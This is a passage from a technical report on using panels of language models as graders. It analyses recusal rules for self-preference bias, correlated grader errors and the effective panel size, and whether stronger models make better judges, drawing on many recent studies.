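The thresholds allow uneven steps between scores, as Dubois and colleagues' method does. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that this additive form makes scores from different raters comparable only if the data fit the model.

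The statistical model may not fit when graders show favouritism. It gives each grader a single severity for every subject, so it can't represent a grader that is strict with unrelated models and lenient with related ones. Some of that leniency will raise the related models' estimated quality. Like averaging, the correction also can't remove an error that all graders share.

### What each recusal rule costs

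Organisers can leave out only the model under test, leave out its whole family, or balance the families so that each has the same total vote. The drawbacks depend on how many models each developer has in the pool. The table below uses an invented pool of ten models, five from developer P, three from Q and two from R. The last row shows the effective number of graders, assuming their errors are independent and equal in size.

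| Rule | Subject from P | Subject from Q | Subject from R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recuse the subject | 9 graders, 4 related | 9 graders, 2 related | 9 graders, 1 related |
| Recuse the family | 5 graders, none related | 7 graders, none related | 8 graders, none related |
| Recuse the subject, then give each developer a third of the vote | 9 graders, worth 8.3 | 9 graders, worth 7.5 | 9 graders, worth 5.9 |

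Leaving out only the model under test keeps the most graders but favours the developer with the most models. If each related grader adds 6.7 points of support, P's models gain 3.0 points and R's gain 0.7.

Recusing the family removes this advantage, but it leaves each of P's models with four fewer graders and makes the severity problem worse. Suppose all ten models are equally good and P's five graders each score one point too low. When organisers recuse only the subject, P's models finish 0.11 points ahead of R's. When they recuse the family, the lead grows to 0.63 points, because none of the five strict graders scores P's models. A family rule therefore needs a severity correction. If the pool has only two developers, that correction is impossible, because each developer's models would be graded only by the other's, and nobody could tell strict graders from weak answers. Adding a third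 family or a few shared outside graders would make it possible to separate the two.

Balancing leaves some favouritism in place, and this cancels in the ranking only if all families favour themselves to the same degree. In the example, every subject gets a third of its votes from relatives. But the families in Awuni and colleagues' experiment favoured themselves to different degrees. With a third of the vote each, Gemma's lift of 8.4 points would add 2.8 points and Llama's 3.4 would add 1.1. The loss of graders mainly affects subjects from small developers, because R's one remaining grader holds a third of the vote on the other R model's answers.

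Recusing the subject's family and correcting for severity is the safest of these rules when the pool includes at least three developers and every subject still has enough graders. If recusal would leave only two or three graders, organisers could instead balance the families and report how the ranking changes when they drop each family in turn. They could also add graders from families they are not testing, as *Polistemics* does, although those graders may have been used to train the subjects, or the subjects to train them.

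### What would settle how much bias remains

The missing experiment would measure each kind of relationship separately. It would need at least three current models from each of several developers, and some student models whose teacher models are known. Each model would answer every question several times, so that one lucky answer would not be mistaken for a grader's preference. Every model would then grade every answer, including its own.

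The questions should include tasks with checkable results and others that independent experts have graded. After adjusting for how harshly each grader scores, researchers could estimate how much extra credit it gives to itself, to a model from the same family, to a model trained on its outputs and to an unrelated model. They could then apply each recusal rule to the same scores and count how many pairs of models end up in the wrong order. If recusing only the model under test produced rankings as accurate as recusing its whole family, removing the extra graders would not improve accuracy.

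A second experiment could test whether predictability causes the family preference. Researchers would rewrite answers to make them more or less predictable to a grader, while experts checked that the content and quality had not changed. If the preference changed with predictability, organisers could reduce it by putting all answers into a common style before grading. Otherwise, they would have to keep relying on the choice of models for the panel.

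## How far the graders make the same mistakes

Recusal keeps out the graders with the most obvious reason to favour an answer, but the remaining ones can still misjudge it together.

### How many independent graders a panel is worth

The effective number of graders is the number of independent graders that would be equivalent to a panel whose graders share errors. Suppose k graders score an answer, each grader's error has variance σ², and any two graders' errors have correlation r.

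1. The variance of the sum of the errors is kσ², plus rσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ways to pair one grader with another.
2. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k.
3. The average of n independent graders would have a variance of σ² ÷ n.
4. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number:

n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

A panel of k graders is worth k independent graders when r is 0 and only one when r is 1. For any value in between, n approaches 1 ÷ r as the panel grows but never reaches it. With r = 0.4, three graders are worth 1.67 independent graders, nine are worth 2.14, and no panel can be worth more than 2.5.

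The same steps with unequal weights give

n = (Σ weight)² ÷ ((1 − r) · Σ weight² + r · (Σ weight)²).

In the earlier example, the graders of C's answer had weights of 3, 3, 2 and 1. With r = 0.4, they are equivalent to 81 ÷ (0.6 × 23 + 0.4 × 81) = 1.75 independent graders, compared with 1.82 for equal weights. If their errors were independent, the figures would be 3.5 and 4. When all four graders are equally accurate, the unequal weights therefore raise the typical error by only 1.8% with shared errors, compared with 6.6% with independent errors. If the tiers differ in accuracy enough to justify 3:2:1, the weights reduce the typical error by about 9%, roughly as much as they would with independent errors.

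This calculation assumes the same error correlation for every pair of graders. If the correlation is instead 0.6 between the two top-tier graders and 0.3 for all other pairs, the panel is equivalent to 1.77 independent graders with tier weights and 1.95 with equal votes. Tier weights then reduce this number by more than they do when all correlations are equal, because they give the most votes to the two graders whose errors are most correlated.

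Pass-or-fail votes need a fuller model, because the correlation between pairs of graders doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. One option is the beta-binomial model, in which graders are usually right about some answers and usually wrong about others. The table applies it to graders that are each right 70% of the time.

| Error correlation | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine | Effective number of nine |
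|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 74.5% | 76.5% | 78.4% | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 72.2% | 72.9% | 73.6% | 2.1 |

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested the beta-binomial model by asking one grader for several votes on the same pair of answers. On two datasets, predictions that assumed independent votes missed the actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 and 9.3 points, while the beta-binomial predictions missed by 0.8 and 0.4. On the harder dataset, repeated votes from Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so taking five votes from the smallest one raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than independent voters would have.

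### A panel of nine from seven developers

Kohli measured how much it helps to mix models from different developers. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items, and the majority verdict of 100 people counted as the right answer. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the better answer was already known.

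Kohli estimated how well independent graders would do by recording how often each model made each kind of mistake, then simulating votes in which each model's mistakes didn't depend on the others'.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of graders | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
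| Expected if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the panel scored 22 points below what independent graders would have achieved and beat its best member by only 0.2 points. On the other datasets, it did worse than that member. Five graders would have been worth 1.96 votes on average, so the last four added only 0.22 of a vote. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

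Unanimous verdicts were also wrong far more often than they would be if the graders' errors were independent. All nine graders agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Every grader was wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Graders' errors can also be correlated because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed on them and running the simulation separately for each group. With three groups, difficulty explained about 7% of the gap on MNLI. With ten, it explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. Difficulty could account for more, since human disagreement may not capture everything that makes an item hard for a model.

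Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the models' output hardly changed the correlation. Asking the graders to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing graders from different developers did little to reduce shared mistakes. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Excluding graders from the same family as the model being graded can still be worthwhile as a guard against favouritism, but it doesn't make the remaining graders independent.

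Changing the weights did not solve the problem either. Weighting each vote by the grader's accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets. This was a weak test of weighting, because the graders' accuracies on MNLI were so close, from 64% to 72%, that the larger group of voters always outweighed the smaller one. The weights could change a verdict only by breaking a tie, and there were 11 ties in 1,000 items. Weights of 3:2:1 could overturn many more verdicts, for better or worse. Weights that took the correlations into account were a stronger test, and they gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. The Dawid–Skene algorithm lost 1.3 points on MNLI and gained 0.8 on AlphaNLI.

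### Why a panel may still be worth having

Supporters of panels can reply that nobody knows which grader is best until people have labelled some answers. In Kohli's study the best grader was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. An organiser who chose Claude for its SNLI results would have got 68.3% on MNLI, below the panel's 72.0%. Even a panel worth two votes can protect organisers from relying on the wrong grader.

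Questionable labels can explain only part of the overlap in the graders' errors. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and at least 80% of the annotators gave the same answer on only 179 of the MNLI items. Where all nine models were wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 graders on the 179 clearer items, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has known answers.

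All four tests asked for a choice from two or three options, and results may differ when graders score written answers. The little evidence available gives no reason to expect their errors to be more independent there. Liu and colleagues' six small graders, which scored written text, had an average error correlation of 0.78, so together they were worth about 1.2 independent graders.

Other panels have been more accurate than any of their members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a panel to check product labels at Amazon, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The panel had 21 graders, made by giving each of seven models three prompts, and it judged 12,726 products in four languages. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent graders. Its majority vote was still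 right for 95.2% of the products, compared with 92.1% for the best single grader.

The way the researchers made the answer key probably exaggerates that lead. A program had generated a label for each product. When the panel agreed with that label, as it did for 88.9% of products, the researchers accepted it without review, and an expert decided only the rest. The panel therefore couldn't be marked wrong on those products. An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and found 12 wrong. Allowing for such errors would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best single set-up would probably lose less, because it may have been right about some of the products that the panel got wrong.

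The study gives clearer evidence that a fixed budget is better spent on different models than on different prompts for one model. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between set-ups that used the same model and 0.34 between set-ups that used different models, so different models may still share many errors. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8% accuracy, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

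In other panels, the gain almost disappeared. *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten panels of three from its five best small graders. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single grader, and used three times as much compute. In an extreme case from financial forecasting, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.96 between trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent forecasters. How much a panel helps therefore has to be measured for each task.

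### Why different models fail on the same answers

Models also make the same mistakes outside grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

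Some of these shared mistakes come from a common origin. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. Some models may also be linked in ways that outsiders can't see. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

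More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from two accurate models. It also found that graders give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. If the trend continues, a panel of leading models will provide fewer independent votes than a panel of weaker ones, though it may still be more accurate.

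Not all of this overlap reflects a flaw in the models. Question writers include wrong options to tempt people, so even independent models would choose some of them more often than others. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake. As models improve, questions with wrong keys should make up a larger share of the apparent errors. These explanations account less easily for the similarity between models from the same company, since all the models faced the same questions and the same key.

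In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked whether graders of a different kind would make different mistakes. The two decision models they tested, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The researchers compared each with low-cost language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, using essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already rated.

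The three language models repeated nearly all of Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, giving the same wrong verdict in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%). The expected share was 50.3%, based on how often they gave that verdict to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. For the Decider's errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated the errors almost as often, at 94.8% for Jev's and 79.8% for the Decider's.

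These samples contain only the decision models' most confident errors. When the researchers counted all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated a share that was 9 to 34 points higher than expected, depending on the dataset. Several people had rated some of the confident errors, and they had disagreed about most of those, so some of the verdicts may be defensible. In all seven datasets, though, the models agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Taking the median verdict never significantly improved on the most accurate single model.

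The causes of these shared mistakes are uncertain. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case every model would miss them. The models may also read criteria too literally, avoid top marks or share training data. The Decider is a version of a Qwen model, and its developer's published training code uses an OpenAI model to label some examples, so two graders with different designs can still learn from related sources.

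### When diversity costs accuracy

Organisers might respond by choosing the graders with the least correlated errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows the drawback. If two graders pass shares p and q of the bad answers, and r is the correlation between those mistakes, the share that both pass is

p · q + r · √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)).

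Suppose two graders each pass 30% of bad answers and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4. Then 17.4% of bad answers get past both graders. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 reduces this to 15.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.4 but lowering each grader's miss rate to 25% reduces it to 13.8%. In this case, cutting the miss rate by a sixth helps more than cutting the correlation by a quarter.

One experiment shows how little choosing models from different families can do by itself to prevent shared mistakes. It tested 15 open-weight models from five families on claims known to be true or false, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models accepted the same false claim almost as often in cross-family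 pairs (8.9% of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another type of classifier, this happened slightly more often in cross-family pairs (8.9%) than in same-family pairs (8.4%). These verdicts came from the models' activations rather than their written answers, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary graders.

### When experts disagree but the models do not

Models can also agree on a question that divides qualified people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination. All the graders had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer.

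The examiners disagreed about three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the section of law that decided the case. The rules do not specify how to mark such an answer. One examiner treated the omission as a failure of reasoning, while the other two considered the reasoning good. The table compares the examiners with Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Disputed answer | Examiners' scores | Average | Three models' scores | Average |
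|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 7, 8 | 5.3 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 1, 7, 7 | 5.0 | 7, 5.5, 7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 2, 6, 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 | 5.7 |

Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers average scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three gave averages between that range and the strict examiner's scores. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and not consistently. Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the three models in the table and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners, so the models were only slightly more consistent than the examiners when the rules were clear.

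The models' average scores were fairly close to the examiners' averages, especially on the first answer. The bigger problem was that the models' scores did not show that the examiners disagreed. An organiser who sent only contested answers for human review would have seen model scores no more than 1.5 points apart and would not have sent these three. The study is small, with three disputed answers to one question and a single strict examiner, and a different group of examiners might have split another way. It still shows that agreement among models can reflect one reading of an unclear rubric, and that adding more models may not add the other reading.

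### Random errors and shared biases

More graders reduce only some of a panel's errors. A grader's error on an answer can be written as

error = b + c + e,

where b is a bias that every grader applies to every answer, c is a mistake that all the graders make on this particular answer, and e is the grader's own random error. Averaging reduces e but leaves b and c unchanged, whatever weights the graders have.

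In the next table, b is half a point and the typical sizes of c and e are 0.6 and 0.8 points. These invented figures give an error correlation of 0.36, the same as in SynthAVE.

| Graders | Typical error of the average | Typical error after removing b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Three graders with their constant bias removed are more accurate than any number of uncorrected graders. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that this bias shifts the average without causing any disagreement, so organisers need some human labels or known answers to measure it.

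The effective number of graders also leaves out b. A correlation measures how errors vary around each grader's average, so a panel's errors could appear independent even if every member was half a point too generous. Rao and Callison-Burch's data contain a strong example of such a bias. On a set of learners' essays, 36.3% of the human ratings were a 4 or 5 out of 5. The three language models and the two versions of Jev each gave those marks at most 4.2% of the time.

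How much shared mistakes matter depends on what the scores are for. A constant bias makes individual scores wrong but does not change the order of the subjects. Mistakes on particular answers mostly cancel over many questions. In the example, c would contribute only about 0.03 points to an average over 400 questions, provided the mistakes were unrelated from one question to the next. But if the graders share a bias towards a feature that some subjects show more than others, such as long answers, adding questions or more such graders does not remove it.

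### How to test whether a panel is independent enough

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) describes a practical test for panels that decide whether claims are true. The test uses claims with planted errors, such as a changed date or name, so the organisers know that the panel should reject each one.

1. Give the claims to every grader separately and record which errors each grader misses.
2. For each pair of graders, calculate the correlation between their misses, then average over the pairs.
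3. Find the share of false claims that every grader accepted, and divide it by the share expected if the misses were independent. If three graders each miss 20% of the errors, the expected share is 0.2³ = 0.8%.
4. Shuffle each grader's misses among the claims 3,000 times, to see how often chance alone produces as many unanimous mistakes.

The test flags a panel if the average correlation is above 0.15, unanimous mistakes are more than 1.5 times as common as expected, and the probability of getting that many by chance is below 5%. A panel of three small models clearly failed. When the errors were in numbers, the models' misses had a correlation of 0.40, and unanimous mistakes were 3.13 times as common as expected. When the errors were in names, the correlation was 0.37 and the ratio was 18.13. The ratios differ so much partly because the same correlation produces a larger ratio when misses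 are rarer. When the same models received a trusted reference text, they never unanimously accepted a false claim.

Zhou and Lin do not assume that a panel is safe because it passes the test. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and graders that catch false dates may still miss the same weak arguments. For open-ended answers, organisers would need examples of each kind of fault that matters to them. They should also shuffle within groups of equally difficult answers, as Kohli did, so that they don't mistake the effect of difficulty for dependence between graders.

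Kohli suggests caution when the effective number of graders is less than half the actual number. This test is useful for judging value for money but less useful for judging accuracy. With a correlation of 0.4, a panel of three passes because its effective number is 1.67, while a panel of nine fails because its effective number is only 2.14. The larger panel is no less accurate, but most of its votes are redundant.

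Contradictory claims can reveal some shared errors without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models, in separate prompts, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. But this test can't distinguish two models that accept only the false claim from two that are right. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. A high rate of contradictions is therefore good evidence against a panel, but a low rate is only weak evidence that its models don't share errors.

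Human labels make a better standard, provided the labelers do not see the models' verdicts first. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that a reference set can share the graders' biases, which would hide the errors it is meant to expose. The paper gives a method for estimating this overlap, but every real panel it tested failed the check required before using the estimate.

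A convincing test would compare the panel with its best member. Organisers would pick that member using half of the labelled answers and make the comparison on the other half, so that a lucky score did not favour it. They could score the second half once with equal votes and once with tier weights, to see whether the top tier's accuracy makes up for any errors its members share. If the panel was more accurate than that member by a useful margin, its graders would be independent enough for that task, even if their effective number were only two.

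Organisers who plan to accept unanimous verdicts without review need to check those verdicts separately. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen unanimous verdicts and find no errors, the true error rate is very likely below 1%. The audit in SynthAVE found no errors in 100 unanimous labels, which shows only that the error rate is very likely below about 3%.

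## Whether stronger models are better graders

Anyone who weights votes by tier assumes that more capable models are better graders and that giving their votes more weight makes the panel more accurate. The first assumption can be true without the second, because a strong model may grade well yet add little to a panel that already has two others like it.

### Three sizes of one model

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about size. It compared GPT-5.4 with its smaller versions, mini and nano, on 1,753 questions. Each question had four answers, and the grader scored each from 1 to 10. The grader was right only if it gave the best answer the highest score, with no tie. Each model scored every answer eight times, which let Lail see how averaging several runs changed the results.

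| Runs averaged | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 64.8% | 52.3% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| 8 | 81.5% | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| 8, with added criteria | 83.6% | 81.5% | Not tested |

The larger model was more accurate in every row, but running a smaller model several times made up for much of the difference. Eight runs of nano were about as accurate as one run of GPT-5.4 and cost 40% as much. Eight runs of mini beat that single run by 7.5 points and cost 20% more. With one sentence of criteria added for each subject, such as an instruction to check that the mathematical reasoning was valid, mini matched eight runs of GPT-5.4 without the criteria.

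Some of the gain from repetition probably comes from breaking ties, which count as mistakes in this test. Averaging eight runs cut the number of ties from 353 to 77. If every tie had been between the best answer and one other, and a coin toss had settled each one, GPT-5.4 would have scored about 82% with one run and 84% with eight. This may be why repetition helped so much here and so little in Yang and colleagues' pairwise tests, where the grader had to pick a winner each time.

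How much a larger grader helped also depended on the task. With eight runs each, GPT-5.4 beat nano by 18.8 points on factual accuracy but by only 2.3 points on precise formatting instructions, where both scored below 45%. On safety, mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4.

Even where size matters, these gaps are too small to justify weights of 3:2:1. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) extends the log-odds formula to questions with more than two options. With four options, and wrong choices spread evenly over the other three, a grader with accuracy p should have a weight of

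log(3p ÷ (1 − p)).

If errors are independent, the right weights for GPT-5.4, mini and nano are about 1.7 : 1.4 : 1 for single runs and 1.3 : 1.2 : 1 for eight runs.

Lail also mixed the scores of GPT-5.4 and mini, giving GPT-5.4 more weight on answers that mini scored inconsistently. On the full dataset, which included the questions used to tune the mixture, it was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.4 alone. On about 343 new questions, it was right 80.2% of the time. With criteria and a scored example added to the prompt, the mixture reached 84.8% on the new questions, compared with 82.6% without mixing on the full dataset. Because there were so few new questions, each result on them has a margin of error of about four points, so the experiment doesn't show whether weighting helps.

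All three graders came from the same developer and generation, and Lail had turned off their reasoning. The results therefore can't show how to place models from different developers in tiers.

### Does general ability predict grading skill?

In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models from several developers by how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to a baseline model's, and again by how closely each model's own verdicts matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 on AlpacaEval and 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of more technical questions.

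These correlations probably overstate the link, because both rankings used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. The researchers also dropped every comparison in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, which removed more than half of them. Without that step, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79.

A second comparison measured how often 23 models, ranging from 2 billion to 405 billion parameters, agreed with people's verdicts. Agreement had a correlation of 0.81 with rank on Chatbot Arena. But among the ten models ranked highest on the Arena, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.2. Qwen 2.5 72B ranked last of those ten, yet it agreed with people more closely than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ranked first. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern suggests that general ability is much more useful for telling strong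 graders from very weak ones than for ranking the strong ones.

The link between model strength and grading accuracy also varies by task. Yang and colleagues found that moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to one 19 times larger raised accuracy from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar, a test designed to mislead graders. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.9%. A different model led each of the three pairwise tests. More accurate graders showed less position bias on LLMBar, but even the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

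A model's general knowledge moderately predicts how well it judges whether requests to a chatbot are safe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) compared ten general-purpose models' scores on knowledge tests with their accuracy as safety graders. The average correlations were 0.62 on a multilingual dataset and 0.68 on English requests containing new slang or recent events. Skill at following instructions did not correlate significantly with grading accuracy. Rankings also varied by language, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. When the researchers explained the unfamiliar terms in the English requests, the older Llama 3.1 70B became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a short explanation can sometimes remove the need for a stronger grader.

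A capable model may also apply its own standard instead of the organisers'. When Alloula and colleagues changed which topics counted as unsafe, the graders' average accuracy on the multilingual requests fell from 67% to 58%. It rose to 68% when the prompt presented the same rules as a way to sort requests into categories 1 and 2, with no mention of safety. The graders could apply the new rules, but the word "unsafe" seems to have led them to use the standard they had learned in training. More accurate graders were not reliably better at adapting to the new rules.

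On some tasks, greater capability has brought almost no improvement. Most newer models were still near chance on Baig and colleagues' research proposals.

### How a weak grader can rank models well

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested how well a weak grader can rank models. It used gpt-oss-20b to grade eleven models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, of which the grader could answer only 4.9% itself. When the grader marked each answer right or wrong, the resulting ranking put 38.2% of model pairs in the wrong order. When it compared answers two at a time and the results were combined with the Bradley–Terry model, the share fell to 20%. On four other benchmarks, its comparisons put only 6% to 9% of pairs in the wrong order.

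Averaging makes this possible. Suppose model A answers a share a of the questions correctly and model B a share b. When only one of them is right, the grader picks that answer with probability q. When both are right or both are wrong, it picks at random. Then

A's win rate = 0.5 + (q − 0.5) × (a − b).

The term a − b appears because it equals the share of questions that only A gets right minus the share that only B gets right. If A is right 70% of the time, B is right 50% of the time and q is 0.6, A wins 52% of comparisons. The grader then needs about 1,700 questions to have a 95% chance of putting A ahead. A grader with q = 0.9 needs only about 100.

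More questions don't help if the grader is biased towards one model. Suppose A and B are both right or both wrong on half the questions, and on those questions the grader chooses B's answer 55% of the time because of its style. A's win rate drops to 49.5%, and extra questions only make it more certain that B will wrongly rank above A.

In Remeli and Hardt's data, both answers were right or both were wrong in about 58% of comparisons. Superficial features helped the ranking in those cases because weaker models tended to have more obvious faults. For example, some kept repeating themselves after giving a final answer. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 as the grader, adding such repetition to one answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%, but had no clear effect when only one of the two answers was correct. A developer could remove this fault without making the model more accurate, and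 the grader would lose a useful clue.

Some weak graders still did poorly with pairwise comparison. With Microsoft's Phi-4, 42% of the pairs on SimpleQA were in the wrong order. Google's Gemma 3 27B did better when it marked answers directly, with 17% of pairs in the wrong order compared with 38% for pairwise comparison. It marked 91% of attempted answers correct, but the few it rejected came mostly from the weakest models. For o3, a strong grader, direct marking worked slightly better on average. All five benchmarks had known answers, so the results may not extend to essays or advice.

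Strong graders therefore matter most when organisers need to trust the score of each answer. For a ranking based on hundreds of questions, treating every model alike can matter more than the grader's strength.

### Replacing top graders with weaker ones

Even if organisers know which graders are best, those graders may not make the best panel. Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested this in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* with 32 models from ten developers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of the three sentence datasets that Kohli had used. A somewhat different panel of 32 judged whether 1,000 online comments were toxic.

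The researchers measured how many people each panel was worth in two ways. One is the number of randomly chosen people whose averaged labels would match the full split of human opinion as closely as the panel does. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% between three labels, and the panel splits 90%, 10% and 0%. The panel's squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. One random person's label has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and the average of m people's labels has an expected squared error of 0.54 ÷ m. The panel is therefore worth 0.54 ÷ 0.14, or about 3.9 people, on this item.

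The other measure, diversity, is the number of randomly chosen people who would depart from the overall human split in as many different ways as the graders do. On the three sentence datasets, the 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people by error and 4.2 to 6.5 by diversity. For toxic comments, the figures were 1.5 and 2.8. The diversity figures are higher because graders can differ from one another in many ways while all leaning away from human opinion in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that shared lean.

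Li and colleagues then checked every possible panel of five (201,376 per dataset) and of seven (3,365,856 per dataset), giving each grader an equal vote. In all eight cases, some panels were both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the most accurate individual graders. A simpler search, which replaced at most two members of that panel, also found improvements every time. The table shows the most diverse panel from this simpler search that was also more accurate than the original.

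| Dataset | Panel size | Accuracy of top panel | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 5 | 73.3% | +0.80 | +27.6% |
| MNLI | 7 | 72.2% | +0.20 | +24.8% |
| SNLI | 5 | 86.9% | +0.25 | +56.0% |
| SNLI | 7 | 85.9% | +1.10 | +52.3% |
| AlphaNLI | 5 | 93.8% | +0.20 | +43.9% |
| AlphaNLI | 7 | 93.9% | +0.10 | +43.0% |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 68.5% | +0.30 | +51.6% |
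| Toxic comments | 7 | 68.6% | +0.10 | +41.9% |

The replaced models ranked from first to sixth for individual accuracy, and their replacements from 15th to 32nd. In the panel of seven for SNLI, Claude Haiku 4.5 (30th) and DeepSeek V3.2 (32nd) replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro (first) and Qwen3.8-max (fourth). The strong models had made many of the same mistakes, which fits the earlier finding that as models improve, their errors become more alike. When the researchers searched for the highest accuracy instead, two swaps added 0.7 to 2.7 points.

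These gains are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items. A search through thousands of panels will find some that do well by luck, and a gain of 0.1 points is one item in 1,000. When they repeated the search with six of the models replaced and on the full sentence datasets, which have about 1,500 to 1,600 items each, accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.26 points. In one rerun on the smaller samples, no panel of five beat the top five. It is safer to conclude that replacing a redundant strong grader with a weaker but different one can leave accuracy the same or only slightly lower.

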